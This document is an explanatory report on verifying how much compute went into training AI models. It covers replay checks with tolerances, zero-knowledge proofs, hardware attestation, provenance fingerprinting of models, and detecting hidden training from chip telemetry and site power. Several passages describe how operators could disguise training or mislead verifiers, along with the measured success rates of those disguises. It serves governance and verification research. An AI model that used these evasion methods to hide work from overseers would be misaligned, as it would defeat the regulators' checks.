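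Software can remove much of the disagreement by fixing the order of operations. Developers using PyTorch, the widely used training software, can make training repeatable on one platform and software version, but generally cannot get identical results across different types of GPU or software versions, according to guidance summarised in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A verifier would thus need the same kind of chips as the operator, which is a problem if the operator designs its own. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to avoid this problem by letting an auditor reproduce a GPU's exact rounding on an ordinary processor. Xia and colleagues report that it does so for matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation in training, on Nvidia GPUs. Ordinary processors are far slower than GPUs, so this method would suit checks of short extracts.

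To make training fully deterministic, the operator would have to give up some of the fastest methods. Nobody appears to have published how much this would slow training on thousands of chips.

### OVIG and exact replay

A verifier who cannot demand identical results needs a tolerance that honest operators rarely exceed and cheats cannot exploit. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) proposed such a tolerance in *OVIG*, for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Before training, someone runs the declared procedure on several types of GPU and measures how much honest results differ. The provider then trains the model and commits to its checkpoints. After the provider has committed, a random draw decides which training intervals a committee will repeat.

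OVIG compares gradients, the corrections that training would apply next, rather than weights. The committee calculates one gradient from its own result and another from the provider's checkpoint, using the same batch of data. It then checks the whole distribution of differences between them, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights among millions of tiny changes.

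Su and colleagues tested four models: Qwen3-4B (a language model with 4 billion parameters), BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They set the tolerance using ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. In each test they falsified 200 of 1,000 intervals, for example by skipping a tenth of each batch or using less precise numbers than declared. OVIG rejected every falsified interval and no honest ones.

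A harder test assumed a provider that knows the tolerance and stays inside it. The provider tried to change the model's answers on 100 chosen examples by mixing in corrections calculated from undeclared data. Without any check, it succeeded on 86 of the 100 with Qwen3-4B. Under OVIG it succeeded on none, because any manipulation small enough to pass was too weak to change an answer.

The memorisation test from 2023 gave no protection, and 86 attempts again succeeded. The weight-distance test from proof-of-learning stopped every attempt on Qwen3-4B when the verifier checked single steps, but none when it checked intervals of 2,000 steps. Su and colleagues wrote their own simplified versions of the rival methods, so the comparison may favour OVIG. Still, the results show that a tolerance that seems strict over one step can be far too loose over thousands.

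Repeating 5 per cent of the training intervals would raise total compute by 14.3 per cent, according to one estimate for a fine-tuning run of a million steps. Repeating 1 per cent would add 3.1 per cent. If the first figure carried over to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the checks would take about 41,000 chip-days, or 1,000 H100s for six weeks. That would be expensive for a regulator, but a small fraction of the cost of the run. A 5 per cent sample of 500 intervals contains 25. If a tenth of all the intervals are false, the sample has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

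The cost estimate probably would not hold for a frontier run, because it is for training 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, less than 1 per cent of the model. A frontier run changes all the weights, and its checkpoints would be thousands of times larger. False alarms could also be a problem. When Su and colleagues applied a tolerance from one dataset to another, it rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would wrongly reject at least one about a quarter of the time. OVIG also relies partly on confiscating a deposit to deter cheating, but in its main examples the deposit is a few hundred dollars, too little to matter to a government.

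ReplayAudit requires exact agreement, with no allowance for rounding differences. Xia and colleagues used deterministic software to repeat 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. This is good evidence that a verifier with matching hardware and software doesn't need a tolerance, at least for small jobs.

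Xia and colleagues also tested whether the operator's own training figures could help choose which steps to check, by looking for unusual changes in the model's error or in the size of its corrections. The method ranked 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate (which sets the size of each correction) as highly unusual, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Compared with purely random checks, it cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests but increased it by 38 per cent in a third. These estimates of the savings are optimistic because the researchers knew where the false steps were when they set the number of checks. The operator also writes these figures itself and could make them look ordinary, so a verifier would be unwise to give up random checks.

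The alternative for mixed hardware is to record how the original chips rounded each number, so that a different chip can round them the same way. Su and colleagues estimate that this method adds 4.75 times as much computing overhead as OVIG and over 1,000 times as much storage. Based on their figures, the extra compute would be about 68 per cent.

### Proofs that reveal nothing

All the reruns described so far require somebody to see the operator's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by convincing a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The operator writes every step of the computation as equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Random challenges then test whether the values satisfy the equations, and a false claim passes with only negligible probability. The verifier can check the finished proof in seconds or less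 on modest hardware and need not trust any chipmaker.

The difficulty is how much work it takes to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang, who also developed ReplayAudit, collected the latest figures in a separate review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a figure for VGG-11, a small image classifier.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
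|---|---|---|
| One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes |
| One full training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| One prediction pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | Just under 15 minutes |

Proving a LoRA training step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for the 10²⁵ FLOP run, which takes 10,000 H100s 29 days, proving it would take 10 million H100s another 29 days. The ratio for full training might well be higher, since LoRA trains only a small part of the model. Liang and colleagues call proofs of full training at this scale "prohibitively expensive".

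The proofs take so much computation largely because they are poorly suited to AI hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply imprecise 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas the proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, often with numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes, and the step fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training is harder to prove than inference because it is long, often involves randomness and has to carry its state from one step to the next.

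Proving only a random sample of steps, as an earlier system called VeriML does, reduces the compute needed. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, proving one step in 10,000 would add 10 per cent to the compute for the run. A run of 100,000 steps would need ten proofs, which would catch an operator who had falsified a tenth of the steps about 65 per cent of the time. This might be tolerable for a treaty, but nobody has shown it for the full training of a large model.

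Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving only how well a finished model scores on test questions, which an auditor picks after the operator has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main parts of the proof took 131 seconds. Because the proof covers only the finished model, the computation it needs does not depend on how long training lasted, and the proof does not show how much compute training used.

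### Attesting a whole operation

Confidential computing can also keep the data private, with far less overhead, if the verifier trusts the hardware. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses it to supply the link between inputs and model that a signed statement lacks. A program in a protected virtual machine loads and hashes the training data, the model's design and the settings, then trains the model and hashes the result. The processor signs a report containing all these hashes, the name of the operation and the GPU's attestation. The verifier learns that an approved program produced this model from these inputs, without repeating any work or seeing the files.

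Large datasets complicate this because they do not fit in protected memory. The program has to read them from an ordinary disk in random order, and the operator could alter the disk in the meantime. The system therefore hashes each record as it is read, together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the hashes into one running value. The final value does not depend on the reading order, but it changes if anyone alters or swaps records.

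Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on a server with an Intel processor and one H100. Training GPT-2 took about 400 minutes, and hashing and signing added 0.014 per cent to the training time when the data fitted in protected memory and 5.6 per cent when it did not. Fine-tuning three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3 per cent longer. These figures exclude the slowdown from confidential computing itself, which Asad and Grunseid measured.

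Even combined, the two overheads are tiny compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof. But the method has not been shown to work for training across several servers, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, so a rival state would have the same reasons to doubt these reports as any other signature from a chip the operator holds.

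*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, which combines sampling with protected hardware to check fine-tuning runs, and includes tests on a model with 14 billion parameters. AFTUNE's overhead was lower for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, mainly because full fine-tuning required hashing all the weights at every checkpoint. Frontier training also changes all the weights, so it may also have the higher overhead.

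### From a transcript to a compute total

A verified transcript gives the number of parameters and tokens, so the verifier can calculate how much compute the run needed, either with the 6ND rule or by counting the operations in the code. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP however efficiently the operator used its chips. This is much better than multiplying chips by days, which requires guessing the utilisation.

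The total covers only the training in the transcript. If the run started from an existing model, the verifier also needs that model's transcript, and so on back to a run that began with random weights. The seed method from 2023 would be especially useful here because it lets the verifier confirm that the first run did begin with random weights. An operator that built on somebody else's published model may have no earlier transcript to show.

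This method does not reveal other runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, a perfect transcript of that run would account for only 1.4 per cent of the chip-days available in 180 days at a site with 100,000 H100s. The operator could have used the rest for a second model that it never released, or for hundreds of failed attempts and preliminary experiments. A verifier who starts from finished models would have no reason to ask for transcripts of that work. To find it, the verifier would have to start from the chips, using snapshots or accounts of chip time, and demand a record of whatever they had been used for.

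Synthetic data creates a similar gap even when the transcript is accurate. Suppose another model with 500 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in this case. Adding the training compute brings the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold if the rules count both. The transcript would contain all the generated text but could omit the compute used to produce it. To include that compute, the rules would have to treat large-scale data generation as a declared job with its own records.

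## Testing a finished model for its origin

When an operator publishes a model or sells access to it, outsiders can use a provenance test to judge whether it descends from another model, even without seeing training records. This matters for tracking compute because a developer who starts from someone else's model needs far less compute. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 17 chip-days, while training from scratch takes about 260,000.

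### Comparing the next word

The simplest tests need only a model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually goes on behaving much like its parent. Their test has four steps:

1. The tester collects random incomplete sentences of five to 20 words. It avoids ones like "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish in the same way.
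2. It gives each sentence to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of control models that are not ancestors of the suspect. It records only the first token of each reply.
3. It calculates μ, the share of sentences on which the suspect and the possible parent produce the same token, and the equivalent share μᵢ for each control.
4. It tests whether μ is higher than every μᵢ by more than chance would explain.

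The last step uses a standard test for comparing two proportions:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

Here T is the number of sentences and m is the average of the two shares. If the suspect agrees with its possible parent on 50 per cent of 1,000 sentences and with the closest control on 40 per cent, z is about 4.5, and chance would produce a gap this large only about four times in a million. Because the suspect has to pass this test against every control, the method applies a correction that keeps the overall risk of a chance result at or below 5 per cent.

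The controls are essential because unrelated models often choose the same token. In one of the two collections Nikolić and colleagues assembled, pairs of separately pretrained models did so 33 per cent of the time on average. Two sizes of GPT-2 agreed 64 per cent of the time.

The two collections contained over 600 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 sentences per model, the test had a precision of 90 to 95 per cent, so 5 to 10 per cent of the links it reported were wrong. Its recall was 80 to 90 per cent, so it missed 10 to 20 per cent of the real links. Precision rose to nearly 100 per cent when the tester checked for one particular parent, but that experiment used randomly chosen models as the wrong parents, and a real dispute is more likely to involve closely related models.

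Using more sentences increased recall but lowered precision. If the suspect agrees with one model 42 per cent of the time and with another 40 per cent, the difference is insignificant over 1,000 sentences (z = 0.9) but significant over 10,000 (z = 2.9). The larger test has found a real resemblance, but similar training data may be the cause. The 5 per cent limit covers only errors due to chance in the choice of sentences, so it is not the overall chance of a false accusation.

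A poor set of controls can make the test unreliable. For instance, a medical model will seem unusually close to another medical model if all the controls are general chatbots. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent for general-purpose models and to below 10 per cent for the more varied collection.

### Comparing wrong answers

Many chat services also add their own instructions to the user's question, which can change a model's exact words without changing the model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It tests how far the suspect model has inherited the source model's "decision regions", each of which is the set of questions on which a model picks a given option.

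Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. It asks the source model each question four times, reordering the options so that each appears once under every letter. It then keeps 40 questions on which the source usually picks the same wrong option, prefers it by a clear margin, and differs from an unrelated model. It uses wrong answers because any capable model may give the right ones. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use shared variants to work out which copy came from which.

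The suspect model then answers the 40 questions in all four orders. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's choice. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version chose the same option on 39 of 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. The detection rate was 93.5 per cent in a separate test that varied the instructions, the sampling settings and the use of retrieved documents.

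The next-word test detected only 19.4 per cent of the related pairs in the main experiment. That comparison put the test at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues used the raw agreement rate without the control models. Many of the suspect models also received their questions in a chat format, while the source model did not. When every model received the same plain format, the next-word test detected 81.6 per cent and Stemma 89.8 per cent.

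The related models included fine-tuned versions, merged versions (which combine the weights of several models), compressed versions (which store each weight with fewer bits) and distilled versions. Zhang and colleagues report only a pooled result, in which Stemma missed 12 of the 98 related pairs. By a count of their model list, 12 pairs involved a distilled model, 14 a merged one and 14 a compressed one. The pooled result would therefore be the same if Stemma had failed on every distilled model and succeeded on everything else.

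Each of the distilled models began as an existing model, which its developer then trained on text from a stronger teacher. Zhang and colleagues count it as related to the model it began as, so their result does not show whether Stemma can identify the teacher. A verifier would want to identify the teacher, because it may be the only link to earlier compute when a student starts from random weights.

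### Comparing weights

A verifier with the weights can use much stronger tests. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) starts with the embeddings, the rows of numbers that a model stores for each token. Rotating all these rows together and adjusting the rest of the model to match would not change its behaviour. Training therefore puts little pressure on the rows' overall orientation, which stays close to the one set by the random starting weights.

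The method finds the rotation that best lines up the embeddings of two models. If one model descends from the other, hardly any rotation is necessary, apart perhaps from a reordering of the columns. For unrelated models, the best rotation is essentially random. The method measures the alignment with a number c, which equals the number of columns n when the match is perfect, and estimates the probability of reaching that value by chance as

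p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for every possible reordering. In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and retrained it on 12 billion tokens. The embeddings had 896 columns and c was 325.9, so p was about 10 to the power of −20,806, which rules out coincidence.

The method made no errors on LeaFBench, a public set of related and unrelated models. It also found known links after developers had trained a model further, cut it down, or used it to build a larger one. Adding random noise to the embeddings ruined the models' performance long before it hid their origin. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some deliberate transformations of the weights might still escape detection.

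A very small p-value does not show how two models came to be related. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights on two datasets. The models with the same starting weights matched, and those that shared only data did not. Each model in a matching pair was fully trained, and neither was a copy of the other.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes a model's fingerprint from its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. This method also works without running the model.

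| Method | Needs from the suspect | Needs from the possible parent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word test | Replies to about 3,000 prompts | Replies to the same prompts, plus suitable control models | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Stemma | Answers to 40 questions in four orders | The model's internal scores for each option, plus one unrelated model | 87.8% detected at 1% false alarms |
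| Embedding alignment | Weights | Weights | No errors on LeaFBench |

Getting access to weights is the hard part of applying a treaty, because companies guard them closely. But the embedding test handles one pair of matrices at a time and runs on modest hardware, so an operator could allow it to run on a computer that both sides trust and release only the result.

### What a match implies about compute

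None of these tests measures compute. A verifier has to combine the result with what the developer has declared, and each of the four combinations has more than one explanation.

| Declaration | Result | Likely meaning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from model A | Match with A | The stated parent is probably right | Both models descend from a third |
| Derived from model A | No match | A large undeclared run, or a different parent | The test missed a real link |
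| Trained from scratch | Match with A | The developer used less compute than it claimed | Shared starting weights or similar data, or A is the copy |
| Trained from scratch | No match | Very little | The parent is not among the candidates |

If a developer declares that its model is derived from another and the test finds a match, the result supports the developer's account of where training started, but not of how much training followed. Zhang and Goldstein's test still detects the parent model after trillions of tokens of further training. A developer could therefore declare a light fine-tune of a 100-billion-parameter model, actually train it on another 5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and still get a match.

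A declared derivative that doesn't match its stated parent would worry a verifier most, because a developer who had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could call it a fine-tune of a free model to avoid the rules. But tests often miss real links. Suppose 100 developers declare derivatives and two of them are lying. At 85 per cent recall, the next-word test would fail to link about 15 of the honest developers' models to their parents, so only two of some 17 failures would be real violations. A developer may also have named the wrong version of the parent. A weight test would clear most of the honest developers. Even if the mismatch remains, the developer could have used very little compute, because it may have started from a model it had no right to use.

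If an operator declares a model original but the test matches it to an existing one, the operator may have overstated the compute used to train it in order to hide other work. For example, an operator with 260,000 chip-days to account for could claim to have trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch, when it had fine-tuned a public one in 17 chip-days and used the remaining time for something forbidden. A provenance test is one of the few checks that could expose this lie without rerunning any training.

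The verifier must first rule out innocent explanations for a match. A test that compares answers can wrongly match two models because their developers used similar training data or built them for the same narrow field. A test that compares weights largely rules out that explanation, but both models may still have started from the same weights. It also cannot show which model was derived from the other, so the verifier needs release dates or saved checkpoints to decide. The chance of a false match also grows with the number of models compared. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, comparing one model with 100 unrelated models gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match.

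If a developer declares a model original and the test finds no match, the developer may be honest, or it may have started from a secret model of its own. A student model trained from random weights on a teacher model's text would probably pass a weight test too, because it didn't inherit the teacher's weights. The verifier also cannot infer the size of the training run, since neither a small original model nor a huge one would match anything.

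### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

A public dispute in July 2025 shows how hard it can be to interpret a match with a model declared as original. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, that is, copying the smaller model's weights into a larger one and continuing to train.

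In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the weights vary within each of four matrices in every layer's attention component, which relates the tokens in a text to one another. This gives four curves from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves and calculated how closely those of different models correlate. Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models in their wider comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves of known derivatives, including an upcycled Qwen model, also stayed close to those of their parents.

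zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the post also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that reads "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

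The copyright line is weak evidence about the weights, because developers often reuse open-source code with its notices intact and can use that code to train a new model from scratch. The correlation is stronger evidence, but Yoon and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. They also put Pangu's claimed training at 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

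The same fingerprint did better in Zhang and Goldstein's later comparison on LeaFBench, where it detected 99.2 per cent of related models at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. However, they note that LeaFBench has no models made by enlarging a smaller one, which is what HonestAGI accused Huawei of doing. They listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin". On this evidence, a common ancestry is plausible but unproven. Both sets of weights were public, so outsiders could run stronger tests, and Huawei could have answered the accusation with early checkpoints or a training transcript.

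Even if the correlation proved that Huawei started from Qwen, it would not show how much compute Huawei used. If Huawei trained only briefly after that, it used much less compute than it claimed, and the model would be poor evidence of what Huawei's chips can do. If it really trained on 13 trillion tokens, it used as much compute as it claimed, and the model's total would also include the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen.

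### Compute inherited from other models

The full total for a derived model is

C_total = C_parent + C_further training + C_data generation

Almost all the compute used to make an ordinary fine-tuned model went into training its parent, so a verifier who counts only the developer's own work would miss it.

Distillation makes the choice of what to count even more important. Suppose a student model with 10 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters, and the teacher took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

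| What the rules count | Total |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Also generating the text | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also training the teacher | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain how to read its articles, count synthetic data generation toward a model's cumulative compute, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. This suggests that the student's compute is at least the middle figure. The recitals do not mention the teacher's own training, and including it would put the student at four times the European threshold.

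Under a separate rule in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties for its changes, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 87,000 chip-days. If the company does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

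The one-third rule keeps small companies from being held responsible for a giant model they have barely changed, but it is a poor guide to total compute. Modifying a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model with another 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would stay below the one-third threshold, yet bring the total to 1.17 × 10²⁵. A treaty that limits capability would probably have to cover the total compute used across the whole chain of modifications. A provenance test could help by identifying the parent model, whose compute may already be on record, but the verifier would still need a transcript or chip records to measure the compute used afterwards.

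### Secret models and missing parents

To test a model's provenance, a verifier needs access to the model and something to compare it with. If an operator trains a model for its own use and never releases it, the verifier has nothing to test. Even if the operator releases a model, the verifier would need other evidence, such as an attested hash, that the operator isn't running a different one in private.

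Secret parent models are a problem too, but companies have a reason to help, because a provenance test may reveal who has stolen their models. A Stemma fingerprint consists of 40 questions and the source model's wrong answers. Developers could give fingerprints to a verifier without handing over the weights, and the verifier could build a library that covers unreleased models. The verifier would have to keep the questions secret, because a suspect model's owner could use them to prepare for the test.

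The published detection rates probably overstate how well the tests that use only answers work. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to avoid detection. That is reasonable for most models on a public website, whose developers often name the parent model themselves. But a state hiding a model's origin would have strong reason to alter it, and neither team measured how many links its test would miss after such changes.

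## Recognising training from telemetry and power use

If an operator trains a model in secret, a provenance test has nothing to examine, but the chips still draw power, heat up and fill their memory. These effects vary with the kind of work. In workload classification, a verifier uses them to judge whether chips are training a model, serving one or doing something else.

Verifiers need a second signal, such as telemetry or power use, because a valid attestation report doesn't show what ran after start-up. If an operator declares that 10,000 chips are answering customers' questions, the verifier could check the signed reports, then use a power meter to see whether the chips' power use is consistent with inference.

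Researchers published the main studies between June and November 2026. They measured at most eight chips at a time and simulated anything larger. Nobody appears to have used these methods to enforce a rule.

### The rhythm of training

In each training step, the chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model this cycle using published measurements. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, calculation takes up 55 to 80 per cent of it, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

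The rhythm is clearer in larger runs because the chips' power use rises and falls together during training. With 10,000 chips, the combined swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If the chips fluctuated independently, their ups and downs would largely cancel, and the combined swing would be only about 100 times that of one chip.

Inference is much less regular. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and the software adds them to the current batch or removes them at every step. Power use therefore fluctuates constantly, with no regular pattern.

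A single chip has no other chips to exchange corrections with, so the training cycle shows only faintly in its power draw. On one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. Researchers who study single chips rely more on other signs, especially the brief drop in power during the weight update, when memory speed limits how much the chip can calculate.

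### Readings from inside the chip

The easiest signals to collect come from telemetry, the routine readings that a chip already produces. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings: how busy the chip and its memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Collecting these once a second causes no measurable slowdown and does not expose the model's weights or data.

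Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other activities such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second window, they calculated 166 figures, such as average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They classified each window using a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time, detecting 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work as training.

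That false-alarm rate is too high to act on directly. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so if the rate held for every window, one chip that never trained anything would cause about 88 false alarms a day. Averaging over longer periods would help, but perhaps not enough, because a permitted job that resembles training may set off an alarm in every window.

The more important test is against an operator who disguises training as something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had already seen. Excluding the last round, it detected an average of 95.2 per cent of training under unfamiliar disguises. In the last round, the evader had full access to the previous classifier, and detection averaged 87 per cent for one family of disguises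 and 43 per cent for the other.

A verifier should probably plan for the lower figures, because a state that wanted to hide training would use an unfamiliar disguise and might steal a copy of the classifier to practise against. The results for training spread over several GPUs are more encouraging, since the runs that matter for tracking use thousands. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of this training when it was disguised, though the largest machine tested was a single server with eight GPUs.

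All these results assume that nobody can falsify the readings. Where operators own their chips, Rahman and Tajdari call for hardware that protects the readings from alteration, signs them so that nobody can substitute or replay old ones, and attests the monitoring program. Telemetry would then depend on the same keys and firmware as an ordinary attestation report, so an operator who had extracted a chip's key could falsify both.

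They also found some evidence for measuring power outside the chip. In 49 tests on a desktop computer, they recorded power at the wall socket with a smart plug. Some disguises made the rest of the computer use 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's own readings did not show this difference.

### A probe on the supply cable

If the verifier owns the sensor, the operator cannot simply report false numbers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. The coil detects changes in the current by sensing the magnetic field around the cable. They sampled the coil's output 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time.

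Their 930 recordings of ordinary work covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common class. Such fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still 92 to 95 per cent at the two slowest rates they tried, the slower of which was about 38,000 samples a second.

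Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. For three of them, a classifier built without examples of that disguise still detected at least 99 per cent of training. For the fourth, the detection rate was between 48 and 88 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval across the models). It rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a rule that checks for the brief drop in power during a weight update. But they designed the rule after studying this disguise, so it may work less well against new ones.

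The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the loss. Losses of that size would stretch the 10²⁵ FLOP run that takes 10,000 H100s 29 days to between 40 and 94 days. A government might tolerate the shorter delay if secrecy mattered enough, but either delay would hurt a company racing its competitors.

A probe is harder to deploy than telemetry because someone has to install one on every monitored chip, protect it from tampering and probably keep inspectors on site.

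### One meter for a whole site

A meter on a building's electricity supply would be far simpler than 100,000 probes, and it can detect the rhythm of training because the chips work in step. Companies keep recordings of power use in real data centres to themselves, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated it. In each five-minute simulation, one large job had 90 per cent of the AI computing power, alongside four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs. The large job was either a hidden training run or the inference that the operator had declared.

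A steady rhythm is easy to find, but in practice the rhythm wanders because every training step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network gets congested. In the simulation, a standard test for one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 23 per cent of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from submarine sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The score of a path is

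V = (1/n) × [Σ Lⱼ − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here n is the number of frames, and Lⱼ measures how far the chosen frequency stands out in frame j, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum counts the steps the path moves between frames, where one step is 0.0625 cycles a second, and λ is the penalty for each step. A training run produces a strong frequency that moves slowly, so the path can follow it with little penalty. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they jump around, and a path that follows them loses more in penalties than it gains.

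This tracker detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at every level of wandering tested, with the alarm threshold set so that 1 per cent of permitted windows raise a false alarm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. An ordinary billing meter is too slow, but a suitable one would not be unusual equipment.

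It is less clear how well the method would find a smaller run. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the main run to as little as 20 per cent of the load and still detected it every time, but the rest of the load in that test was other training and fine-tuning. They did not test a case such as 10,000 chips training a model at a site where another 90,000 were serving customers.

### From five-minute alarms to a verdict

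With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window, a site doing only permitted work would raise about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. Inspectors could not follow up on that many, so the verifier has to combine the windows into one verdict.

Kimpson and colleagues do this by first comparing each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. The share that score at least as high is p. They turn it into a measure of evidence,

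e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the values of e from successive windows, raising an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A suspicious window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so five such windows in a row would be enough. A typical permitted window has p around 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.7, so an occasional high score soon fades. In theory, this limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a compliant site to one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches, provided the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, it raised three.

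They then simulated operators who know exactly how the detector works and try to hide the rhythm. They tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings in total, and the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The table gives the results for the two most effective kinds.

| | Windows hidden | Runs caught within a day | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
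| Hardest to detect | 73% | 87% | 93% |
| Second hardest | 55% | 100%, all within six hours | 267% |

Both forms make training less effective without slowing the chips, so the operator needs more computation to reach the same quality. With 93 per cent more computation, the 29-day run on 10,000 H100s would take 56 days. The operator would also have to explain almost twice as much chip time in any compute accounting.

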